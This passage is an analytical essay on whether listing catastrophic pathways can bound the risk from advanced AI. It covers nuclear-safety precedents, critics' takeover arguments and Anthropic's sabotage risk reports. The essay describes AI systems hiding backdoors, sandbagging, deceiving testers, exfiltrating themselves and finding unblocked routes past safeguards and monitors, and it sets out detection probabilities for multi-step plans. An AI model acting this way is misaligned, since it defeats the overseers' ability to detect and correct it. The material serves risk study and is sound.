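# Whether a list of catastrophic scenarios can bound the risk from advanced AI

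## What it means to bound risk with a list of scenarios

Companies that build advanced AI must decide whether each new system is safe enough to use and to release. Many of them list the catastrophes they want to prevent, describe how the system could cause them, add safeguards against those scenarios, and conclude that the risk is low. Regulators have started to ask for similar work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

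However, a list includes only the scenarios somebody thought of, and people disagree about whether it can ever show that a system's total risk is low. Critics of nuclear safety studies raised this problem in the 1970s. Decades later, the nuclear risk analyst B. John Garrick wrote in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018) that incompleteness stood out above every other criticism of his field's methods.

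Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) illustrates the whole procedure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, automated research that runs too fast for society to absorb, chemical and biological weapons of known types, and novel chemical and biological weapons. It worried that individuals or small groups with few resources might use a model to obtain weapons of known types. Its safeguards against this were automatic filters on conversations, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, checks on users exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible", and reached the same verdict on sabotage after working through eight separate pathways.

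The scenarios on such lists mostly come from discussion. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting in their published frameworks, but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

### Terms

The vocabulary comes from engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which row *i* lists a scenario *s*ᵢ, its probability *p*ᵢ and its damage *x*ᵢ. The risk is the set of all rows, *R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}.

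Here, a scenario is a described course of events that ends in serious harm. A pathway is a scenario that describes how an AI system could cause or enable a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues use "threat model" only for cases with an adversary who intends harm, while AI developers also use it for dangers that arise from the system's own conduct. In the developers' broader sense, a threat model describes who or what could cause a kind of catastrophe, by which pathways, and how plausibly.

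A hazard is a source of danger, and the risk it poses depends on the safeguards against it. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat but a small risk to a passenger on a large liner. The liner is a safeguard, meaning a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Adding safeguards reduces risk but never eliminates it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't. People who rely on a list of scenarios lack even this safeguard against any hazard the list omits.

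A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A list of pathways can supply the outline of a safety case but is not itself one, and Touzet and colleagues warn that writing a safety case does not replace a thorough search for scenarios. A bound is a justified upper limit on total risk, including risks the analysts did not examine.

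### Listed and unlisted risk

Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering American assessment of nuclear plants from 1975. The true list of scenarios is infinite, the critic argued, and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care will make the result trustworthy; the scenarios to worry about are those "you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick granted that this exposed a gap in the method. Their repair was to add one more row to the table, *s*ₙ₊₁, under the heading "other". The table then covers everything by definition, and the risk falls into two parts:

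total risk = risk through listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways

The equation is exact for expected harm, provided that each course of events is counted in only one of the two parts. For the probability of at least one catastrophe, the two parts can overlap. If they do, their sum is a little too high but is still a valid upper limit.

Anthropic adopted a version of this equation in its risk report of August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the company split the expected harm from misaligned behaviour into harm that arises naturally through the pathways on its list, harm that arises naturally outside them, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. Misaligned behaviour here means, roughly, conduct that a well-informed person would find unethical or contrary to the model's intended character. In *Anthropic Risk Report*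 (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the report's basic equation an accounting identity that is true but not obviously a useful way to think about the problem. The equation does at least show which quantity still needs an argument.

Suppose that ten listed pathways each carry a 0.4% chance per year of ending in catastrophe, and that all unlisted pathways together carry 1%. If engineers then build safeguards that work only on the listed pathways, the 1% risk from the unlisted ones remains.

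| | Listed | Unlisted | Total | Listed share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | 4% | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| Listed risk cut 100-fold | 0.04% | 1% | 1.04% | about 4% |
| Listed risk cut 10,000-fold | 0.0004% | 1% | 1.0004% | about 0.04% |

The first safeguards cut total risk by almost four fifths. A further hundredfold reduction in the listed risk would barely lower the total, because the unlisted risk keeps it from falling below 1%. If the unlisted risk were 0.001% instead, the first safeguards would bring the total down to 0.041%. An analyst who studied only the ten listed pathways would see the same evidence in both cases.

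A bound on total risk therefore also requires a limit on unlisted risk. If listed risk is at most *a* and unlisted risk at most *b*, total risk is at most *a* + *b*, but work on the listed pathways establishes only *a*. A claim that the list covers most of the risk can help supply *b* only if it concerns the residual risk, or if there is reason to think that the same safeguards also reduce unlisted risk. In the last column of the table, a list that covered 80% of the risk before the safeguards covers about 4% of it afterwards, because the safeguards removed most of the listed risk and were assumed to leave unlisted risk unchanged. In practice, they may sometimes reduce unlisted risk too.

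Which scenarios are listed also depends on who writes the list. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observed that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Broad headings also make it unclear which scenarios a list includes. "Pipe break" in a reactor study stands for breaks of many kinds and sizes, and an analyst could make any list look complete by adding an entry such as "the AI system does something terrible". Here, a pathway counts as listed only if someone has named and examined it.

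### Three claims about what a list achieves

People who argue about lists often run together three claims that need very different support.

The most modest claim is that a list helps engineers find and fix dangers. This is true if the list leads them to find and fix even one real flaw, whatever it leaves out. Nuclear engineers often use their risk estimates only for this purpose. SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, describes the estimates for individual plants as a platform for operators, regulators and peers to discuss safety, and adds that they are not meant to represent the true risk of running a plant.

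A larger claim is that the list supports a judgement that risk is low. Omissions matter to this claim because the judgement concerns total risk. In Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), general evidence about a model's abilities and tendencies gave strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable and undetected effort. It gave less reassurance against harms that could follow from a single act, and the company went on to examine pathways one by one. Examining pathways can raise or lower a reasonable person's confidence without producing a number. Mowshowitz accepts that such a list is useful, even necessary, but denies that it is sufficient for Anthropic's conclusion.

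Judgements of this sort usually express the level of risk in adjectives. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts such judgements with quantitative analysis, which describes risk by a probability distribution over outcomes. A change of adjective can still be informative. In the documentation for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. But Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition of the boundary between "very low" and "low". Without one, the verdict doesn't set a limit that later events could show to be wrong.

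The strongest claim is that the list can be used to prove an upper limit on total risk. Supporting this claim requires a figure for the risk from unlisted scenarios and a defence of that figure.

A decision does not always need a proof of this kind. Kaplan and Garrick answered their critic that every alternative to a nuclear reactor also has unlisted scenarios, so an incomplete list alone cannot count against reactors. Their answer is good when the options have unlisted risks of similar size. It is weaker when one option is much newer than the others and people have had less time to find its faults. It also gives no upper limit on the risk of any option.

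### How a list comes to miss something

Sometimes nobody involved has imagined the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching for his mail was risky, he would have said of course not, and given what he knew, he would have been right. Legal definitions of risk can exclude this kind of hazard. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal that follows California law on this point, limits "catastrophic risk" to risk that is foreseeable and material.

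In other cases analysts considered a hazard but excluded it as too unlikely, too mild or outside the scope of the exercise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they justify such exclusions. One framework scored 0% because it left out nuclear and radiological risks, automated AI research and manipulation without giving any reason. It also scored 0% for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a system without a fixed target to find dangers that nobody has yet described. A wider search doesn't help with a hazard that analysts have already found and excluded, but a written record of exclusions lets others challenge the reasons. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asked for such a record when he wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated.

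A list can also include every part of an accident but omit the combination that causes it. At Fukushima in 2011, reactor Unit 1 lost the ability to remove its decay heat, the heat that nuclear fuel gives off after shutdown. Garrick traces the loss to a failure to understand how the logic controlling certain valves would behave under degraded conditions. Engineers were familiar with valves, control logic and damaged plant. But fifty known conditions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and no team examines them all. AI systems can also be combined in many ways, since the same model can run with different tools, permissions and connections to other software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes safety frameworks for concentrating on model capabilities, which can hide the risks that come from how people configure and connect models. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*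 (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues want developers to look for failures that cascade from one connected system to the next.

### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

Critics of lists often say that the risk has a "heavy tail", and they may mean either of two things.

They may mean that there are very many rare kinds of event, which together make up a large share of the total. For example, a jammed front door, a wasp in the car and a neighbour locked out of her house may each make someone late for work only once a decade, but together such events can cause a good part of a year's late arrivals. Developers of self-driving cars face the same pattern in unusual situations on the road. Working through a list reduces this kind of risk slowly. If 10,000 kinds of failure each have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given year, they add up to about 1% a year, and a team that finds and blocks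 500 of them has removed only a twentieth of that.

Or they may mean that a few events are severe enough to account for most of the total harm. For example, a town might have 2,000 homes, where each household breaks £50 worth of crockery and furniture a year and one house a year burns down at a cost of £400,000. The breakages come to £100,000, so the fire accounts for four fifths of the loss. A list of household mishaps that included every kind of breakage but omitted fire could look nearly complete while leaving out most of the loss.

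Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Severity varies enormously among AI failures. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control over AI systems by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, to "strict" loss of control, which includes human extinction. A list that contains almost every kind of failure might still miss most of the expected harm if it omits a strict loss of control.

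### The main positions

Some critics hold that no list of catastrophic pathways can show that an advanced AI system is safe, because nothing justifies assuming that the unlisted risk is small. Defenders of the practice, including Anthropic, reply that a list can support a judgement of low risk if its entries are representative, so that strong defences against them would also stop most of the pathways it omits. Others would argue for safety without a list, for instance by showing that a system lacks the abilities needed to cause any serious harm.

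## The case that a list of takeover pathways cannot establish safety

Critics argue most forcefully about takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people and people can't get it back. Many of their arguments come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and where Nate Soares is president. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's list useful but insufficient, agrees with much of their conclusion. The critics give several separate reasons to doubt that blocking every listed pathway would make takeover unlikely, some of which hold only if AI systems become far more capable than people.

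### An opponent picks the open route

An AI system with harmful aims and enough ability would look for a route that nobody had blocked, whereas storms and metal fatigue occur regardless of where the safeguards are. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a power-seeking AI system, which would work against the people trying to contain it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

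Suppose there are 20 routes to a takeover. Engineers have listed 19 of them and can stop 99% of attempts on each. Nobody has thought of the twentieth, so it is open. If an attempt falls on one of the 20 at random, its chance of success is

(19 × 0.01 + 1 × 1) / 20 = 0.0595

or about 6%. An opponent who finds the open route succeeds almost every time. If the engineers improved their safeguards to stop 99.99% of attempts on the listed routes, the chance for a random attempt would fall to 5%, and the opponent would not be affected at all.

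Safeguards can even push risk onto the unlisted route. Before the engineers blocked anything, all 20 routes worked equally well, so an opponent with no preference would have taken the unlisted one a twentieth of the time. Once safeguards cover the other 19, an opponent who knows of the gap takes the unlisted one every time. The safeguards cut the success rate of random attempts from 100% to 6%, but they did not reduce the success rate of that opponent.

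However, the opponent has to find the gap. If it does so with probability *q*, and otherwise tries a listed route, it succeeds with probability *q* + 0.01(1 − *q*), which is about 11% when *q* is 0.1 and about 50% when *q* is 0.5. An analyst can't determine *q* from the list. The risk also depends on detection. An opponent that knew only the 19 listed routes, but could try each of them once undetected, would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. If people shut it down after its first failure, it would have a 1% chance.

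Carlsmith gives reasons to think detection would be a constraint. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and future defenders would have AI tools of their own. He warns against equating "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable". But he notes that a strategically sophisticated system is less likely to make attempts that would probably fail, which would leave defenders fewer failures to learn from.

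Finding a gap in a safeguard does not take much intelligence, since mutation and selection can do it. Carlsmith describes an attempt by the computer scientist Charles Ofria to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, Ofria's program tested the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them slipped through.

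A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay arguing that people cannot remove a risk made up mostly of rare events by fixing problems as they come up, gave a different reply. The commenter thought that an AI system working competently against people was another kind of problem, because an existential catastrophe is very hard to cause by mistake and what matters is whether the system is trying to cause one. On this view, developers who got the system's aims right wouldn't need to find every route to catastrophe. The essay's author answered that translating human wishes into an AI system's objectives also involves a great many odd cases.

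If safety depends on a system's aims, developers need good evidence about those aims, and the system could corrupt that evidence. Carlsmith points out that a system may have an incentive to deceive its testers if passing a test would serve its aims. Engineers testing an aeroplane don't have to worry that it will deceive them. Carlsmith considers computer security the closest existing parallel, because people in that field also have to anticipate an adversary's choices.

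### Abilities nobody thought to test

Developers often argue that a pathway is closed because a model failed tests of the abilities it would need. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reply in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests establish only the minimum a model can do. A model that completes a task has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

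Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a kind of memory error) in CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work. It exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Those testers knew which ability to look for, but Barnett and Thiergart also worry about abilities that nobody would think to test. Models learn from a far wider range of material than any person does, so a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. A model might also underperform on purpose. Testers can train it further on examples of known kinds of attack to reveal its real ability, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that no human has invented.

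Testers also can't rely on early warnings. Several companies assume in their safety frameworks that milder "precursor" abilities will appear long enough before the dangerous ones to leave time to act. Barnett and Thiergart think the two could appear together, for instance if a single advance in training produced both.

An AI system needn't be smarter than people to find a takeover pathway missing from their list. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a system less competent than a human overall could still surprise people because it was searching among possibilities that humans handle badly. He reserved a stronger term for systems that know facts we don't. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't have understood an air conditioner even if they had been shown a sketch of one.

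Developments since December 2024 make unfamiliar abilities more plausible. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes systems that had struggled with basic reasoning two years earlier and were now solving advanced mathematical problems and diagnosing illnesses at expert level. Surprising test results have also changed a developer's verdict, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1. Both developments count against the assumption that testers know roughly what a new model can do, though neither shows that a model has found a route to catastrophe that humans had missed.

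Barnett and Thiergart themselves give part of the best reply, which is that for misuse by people, testers need only find what an attacker could get out of the model. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions without safety training. They can probably outdo amateurs, though perhaps not a well-funded state, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals the model. The reply doesn't apply to a system acting on its own, which might use its abilities better than any tester could.

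The Naptime result can also be read more hopefully than Barnett and Thiergart read it, since further testing revealed the hidden ability. In an exchange with Soares, Carlsmith expected developers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems in limited settings, seeing what went wrong and correcting it. Such evidence can reasonably lower an estimate of the risk, but it can't set an upper limit on abilities that nobody has looked for.

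### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the demand that critics describe how an AI system would win. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* by imagining a match against the chess program Stockfish 17. They could easily predict that Stockfish would win, but not which moves it would make, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. Yudkowsky gave a similar example earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, where a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

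Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains how someone can be surer of a result than of the steps that lead to it. In its example, a person assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, might make next. A second program, "RandomBlue", draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to do much better against RandomBlue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news because it is probably strong, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

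An analyst of takeover pathways could make the same mistake by treating an AI system's choices as random draws. The analyst might assign a sensible probability to each action the system could take next and still misjudge how the contest would end.

How safe the prediction is depends on the size of the gap in ability. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, a player who is *D* points ahead has an expected score per game of

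*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives ratings of about 2,700 for a grandmaster, 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 3,549 for Stockfish 14. By the formula, Carlsen should score about 71% against that grandmaster, and Stockfish about 98% against Carlsen. The confident prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares make needs a gap more like Stockfish's lead over Carlsen.

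*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* and the discussion beneath it point out that Stockfish misjudges some positions that humans evaluate easily, yet still dominates the game. Examples of AI systems making silly mistakes are therefore weak evidence that people would win a contest against them.

Better objections concern how the world differs from a chess game. Chess players start with equal forces, while an AI system would start with little and humanity with almost everything. Luck also matters more in the world than in chess. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* compared acting in the world to forecasting the weather a year ahead, where even a much cleverer person would struggle to do better than others in a single try. An advantage that helps on average over a long time might not decide one struggle for control.

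Developers might hope to confine an AI system to a setting with no winning strategy, which would work only if the system could not act outside that setting. Yudkowsky grants that in tic-tac-toe even a flawless player gets no better than a draw against someone who has learned how to avoid losing, but he adds that this holds only while the player stays inside the game. A system that could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would not be confined to the game.

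Chess players also know what their opponent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that a capable AI system will achieve whatever goal it pursues, so they need a separate argument that its aims would conflict with ours. People dispute that argument. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results offered as support for the idea that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. Someone who accepts both premises, a large capability gap and conflicting aims, has good reason to doubt that blocking every pathway on a list would establish safety. Without those premises, we can learn little about a particular AI system from the chess comparison.

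### One route or many

Carlsmith and Soares both put numbers on the risk of takeover, and much of their disagreement comes from how they divide it up. Carlsmith split it into six conditions and judged each on the assumption that the earlier ones held. By 2070:

1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
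3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's first four probabilities multiply to 13.5%, and multiplying by the last two lowers the total to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

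In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate was low because of his method, which multiplies the probabilities of several conditions. A forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each condition near 50%, so six conditions multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares's own figures for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

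In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, Soares then listed instead what would have to go right for humanity to survive. A leading organisation would need a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and everyone would have to avoid leaking the technology. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

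Multiplying probabilities can understate the chance of survival as well as the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that survival requires ten things to go right, and that there is a 30% chance that the world is competent enough to manage each with probability 99%. Otherwise it manages each with probability 50%. Each then has about a 65% chance overall of going right, and a forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply to get a 1.3% chance of survival. The true chance in this example is about 27%, nearly all of it from the case in which the world is competent.

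Soares acknowledges that his conditions for survival are correlated and that listing more of them cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Some also trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution could make up for poor coordination. His claim is therefore weaker than the claim that ruin has many independent routes.

His items are mostly ways for people to fail at preventing a takeover, not attack routes, so an engineer could accept all of them and still think that a list of the methods an AI system might use was nearly complete. But they do show how narrow such a list can be if it describes only what the system does and leaves out leaks, haste and bad judgement. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, which faults forecasts like Carlsmith's for missing dangers, argues, for example, that if one person's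 mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't help much that most people would have seen it coming.

Carlsmith's conditions are broader than a list of pathways, because the fifth covers disempowerment by any means, including means nobody has thought of. He could therefore tell Soares that the "things we can't think of right now" are plausibly the largest group of dangerous capabilities by far, and also that he doubted his conditions missed many routes to catastrophe. He still calls his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. So a low estimate of this kind can't serve as an upper limit on the total risk.

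*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests asking instead how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Answering that question means considering side effects that an analyst working through scenarios one at a time can miss. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one scenario can make another more likely. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may reduce misuse but may also concentrate power.

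### Whether the case proves too much

Everything engineers build can fail in ways nobody foresaw. If this alone ruled out a judgement of safety, nobody could call a bridge safe. Commenters on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* made a similar point about software, which big technology companies build by writing buggy programs and fixing problems as they come up. The essay's author replied that these companies' products can tolerate bugs. If even one bug in a hundred at Google or Microsoft killed somebody, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business.

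The author's example of a business that couldn't tolerate bugs was the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012, someone at the firm accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real market. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then it had ruined the company. The error was in how the firm deployed the software, which was not part of what it tested.

Carlsmith offers a narrower argument that does not apply to bridges. Engineers understand the physical principles that govern a bridge, and when one falls, the harm is limited and they can learn from it. He thinks a capable system that seeks power is more like an escaped virus, which keeps spreading. If a building stored a virus able to kill almost everyone, he would expect the building to withstand a nuclear attack, which nobody expects of a bridge.

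Yet people manage opponents without listing everything they might do. Carlsmith describes hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Carlsmith pays him, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft, but has no list of every way Bob could steal. The arrangement works because Bob is not too good at hacking or avoiding detection. If every unlisted route were fatal, hiring Bob would be unsafe too, so the argument must be wrong in that form. Critics can still say that precautions that work on Bob may fail against someone far more able.

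Another objection is that nobody can test for a danger if no one can describe how it would come about. If a critic can't say what the attack would look like, no safeguard that engineers demonstrate will count as an answer. Soares does say he would change his mind if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it is about everything else, but that condition concerns institutions, and engineers can't check it by examining a model.

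The dispute between Soares and Carlsmith is partly testable, because they expect different things to happen before a catastrophe. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will cause increasingly severe accidents that people manage to contain. Soares expects few large warnings, because he thinks an AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would need only a little more ability to kill everyone. A series of very damaging but contained accidents would count against his view. A decade without such accidents would settle much less, since he would expect that too.

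### How large a gap the critics need

titotal, commenting on Soares's list of what must go right, objected that it took for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity and did not even state this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the list, answered with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After about 72 hours it had surpassed what humans had learned in 2,500 years. Bensinger called this a strong hint that human ability in science is similarly easy to beat, though not a proof.

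However, Go is a closed game with fixed rules, and AI systems' recent gains in mathematics and medicine don't show how good they would be at hiding what they do or holding on to stolen resources. Carlsmith adds that a system could outperform the best individuals by a wide margin and still lose to well-organised groups of people with the best tools, including other AI systems. The chess comparison and Soares's figure of over 90% both depend on AI having a large lead in the skills a takeover would use.

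The argument from unfamiliar abilities requires a system that differs from people, but not one that surpasses them. The argument about the open route requires only an opponent that can find one gap, as human burglars and hackers do every day. These are the critics' better arguments when applied to present systems, but a gap in one safeguard rarely leads all the way to a takeover. Suppose a takeover took five steps and the system had to get past people at each one. A system with a 60% chance of success at each step would complete all five about 8% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would do so 77% of the time.

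## The case for judging safety pathway by pathway

Anthropic defends its list mainly with arguments about its current models, and doesn't claim that its safeguards would hold against an opponent of unlimited ability. When it released its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Like the pilot, its later reports present general evidence of this kind and also examine each pathway. The case for the list depends on how well the two complement each other.

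### From nine pathways to eight

The reports grew out of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that Anthropic (2023) has revised repeatedly. Once its models reached a certain level of skill at AI research, the policy required the company to write a case identifying "the most immediate and relevant misalignment risks" and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had already promised sabotage reports for all later models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A new version of the policy that month introduced broader, regular risk reports. The original commitment covered only the most pressing misalignment risks, so a list that left out remote ones could still satisfy it.

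The pilot had nine pathways, and the February report had eight. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, had six. Anthropic went back to eight in August, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

| Report | Main models | Pathways | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | very low, but not completely negligible |
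| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Model 2 | 8 | low |

The February and August lists contain the same eight pathways. In plain words, an AI model could:

1. hold back effort on safety research across many tasks, so that the work as a whole suffers;
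2. undermine particular pieces of safety research;
3. hide backdoors in code for a later misaligned model to use;
4. tamper with the training data of later models;
5. copy itself out of the company's computers and run on its own elsewhere;
6. keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company;
7. undermine research at another AI developer with large resources;
8. undermine decisions in a major government.

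These events matter because they could make a later catastrophe more likely, though none is a catastrophe itself. Anthropic concentrated on versions that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance would otherwise be 4%, a successful act of this kind would raise it to 6%, so a model with a 1% chance of committing such an act would add 0.02 percentage points. This helps explain how a company can take sabotage seriously and still call the risk very low. Such additions accumulate across developers, and in February Anthropic also considered how large the risk would be if every AI company had models and practices like its own.

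The April list omitted the last two pathways, both of which run through other organisations. Mythos Preview had gone first to Anthropic's own staff and then to a small set of customers. Anthropic judged that this limited release reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave them out. A list of pathways therefore partly describes how people use a model. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone the following week, the list would have been out of date even though the model had not changed.

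Anthropic also changed which harms the list was meant to cover. In February it counted inadvertent harm, including innocent mistakes at critical moments. In April it excluded "honest mistakes", though it still counted unintended side effects of misaligned actions, and it excluded mistakes again in August. The February report would therefore have covered a model that carelessly ruined an important safety experiment, but the later ones would not. Even a perfect list of misalignment pathways would limit only the harm from misalignment. Mistakes and misuse need separate assessments, like the ones Anthropic does for chemical and biological weapons.

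### What makes a list representative

In April, Anthropic called its six pathways "sufficiently representative of the risks we intend this report to cover", but did not say they were the only ones. A representative list can be useful without being complete, just as a water company can test the taps in eight houses to learn about the water in a whole street. The tests will probably detect contamination in the main, but they won't detect a lead pipe in a house that wasn't tested.

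So the argument works to the extent that pathways share their main causes and obstacles. Anthropic's pathways have a good deal in common. Two concern safety research, two would help later models, two would take a model out of its developer's control, and two would harm other organisations. In most of them, a model would need some disposition to do harm, an opportunity, the skill to use it, and a way to avoid detection.

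Suppose a model tried something absent from the list, such as distorting a company's forecasts so that managers cut the security budget. It would need the same things as in the eight listed scenarios. It would have to be disposed to bring about the cut, and it would have to distort figures in many documents without anyone asking why. Evidence that the model has no such disposition, or that its human or AI colleagues would notice the pattern, would therefore count against this plan as much as against the eight.

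The number of separate actions matters here. In August Anthropic argued that it would probably limit the harm from most attempts inside the company that people could still reverse. As Mowshowitz summarises the reasoning, a model would have to think about the plan so much that somebody would catch it at least once. If a plan takes *n* actions and people notice each with probability *d*, independently of the others, they notice at least one with probability

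1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* at 10%, a plan of 30 actions has a 96% chance of being detected, compared with 10% for a plan of one action. The formula applies to both listed and unlisted plans, provided they take many steps and people don't overlook all the steps for the same reason. Mowshowitz doubts a further assumption, that the conduct would look different from the minor misbehaviour developers already see and tolerate.

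This is also why the pilot's general evidence was less reassuring about harm from a single act. A model might behave badly only in rare circumstances, and those circumstances might include a good opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic said in April that it expected such coincidences to be rare but possible. The pathways it has studied tell it less about any unlisted pathway of this sort.

### Evidence that covers every pathway

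In April Anthropic divided the question in two. A model causes harm through a pathway only if it attempts the harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so for any pathway

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Evidence about the model's conduct and training helps assess the first factor, and evidence about security and monitoring helps assess the second. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the list. It said it couldn't rule out any pathway solely because of limits on what the model could access.

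The first factor lets defenders answer the problem of the open route, which arises only if an opponent is looking for one. If the chance that a model would ever attempt serious harm is at most 1%, then the chance that it deliberately causes such harm is also at most 1%, even if every unlisted route is open. Analysts can draw this conclusion without naming those routes.

Someone still has to justify the 1%. Before turning to individual pathways in February, Anthropic made four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6:

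- Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- An alignment assessment, meaning a broad set of tests of how the model behaves, found no dangerous goal that it pursued coherently.
- The model lacked the ability to undermine that assessment.
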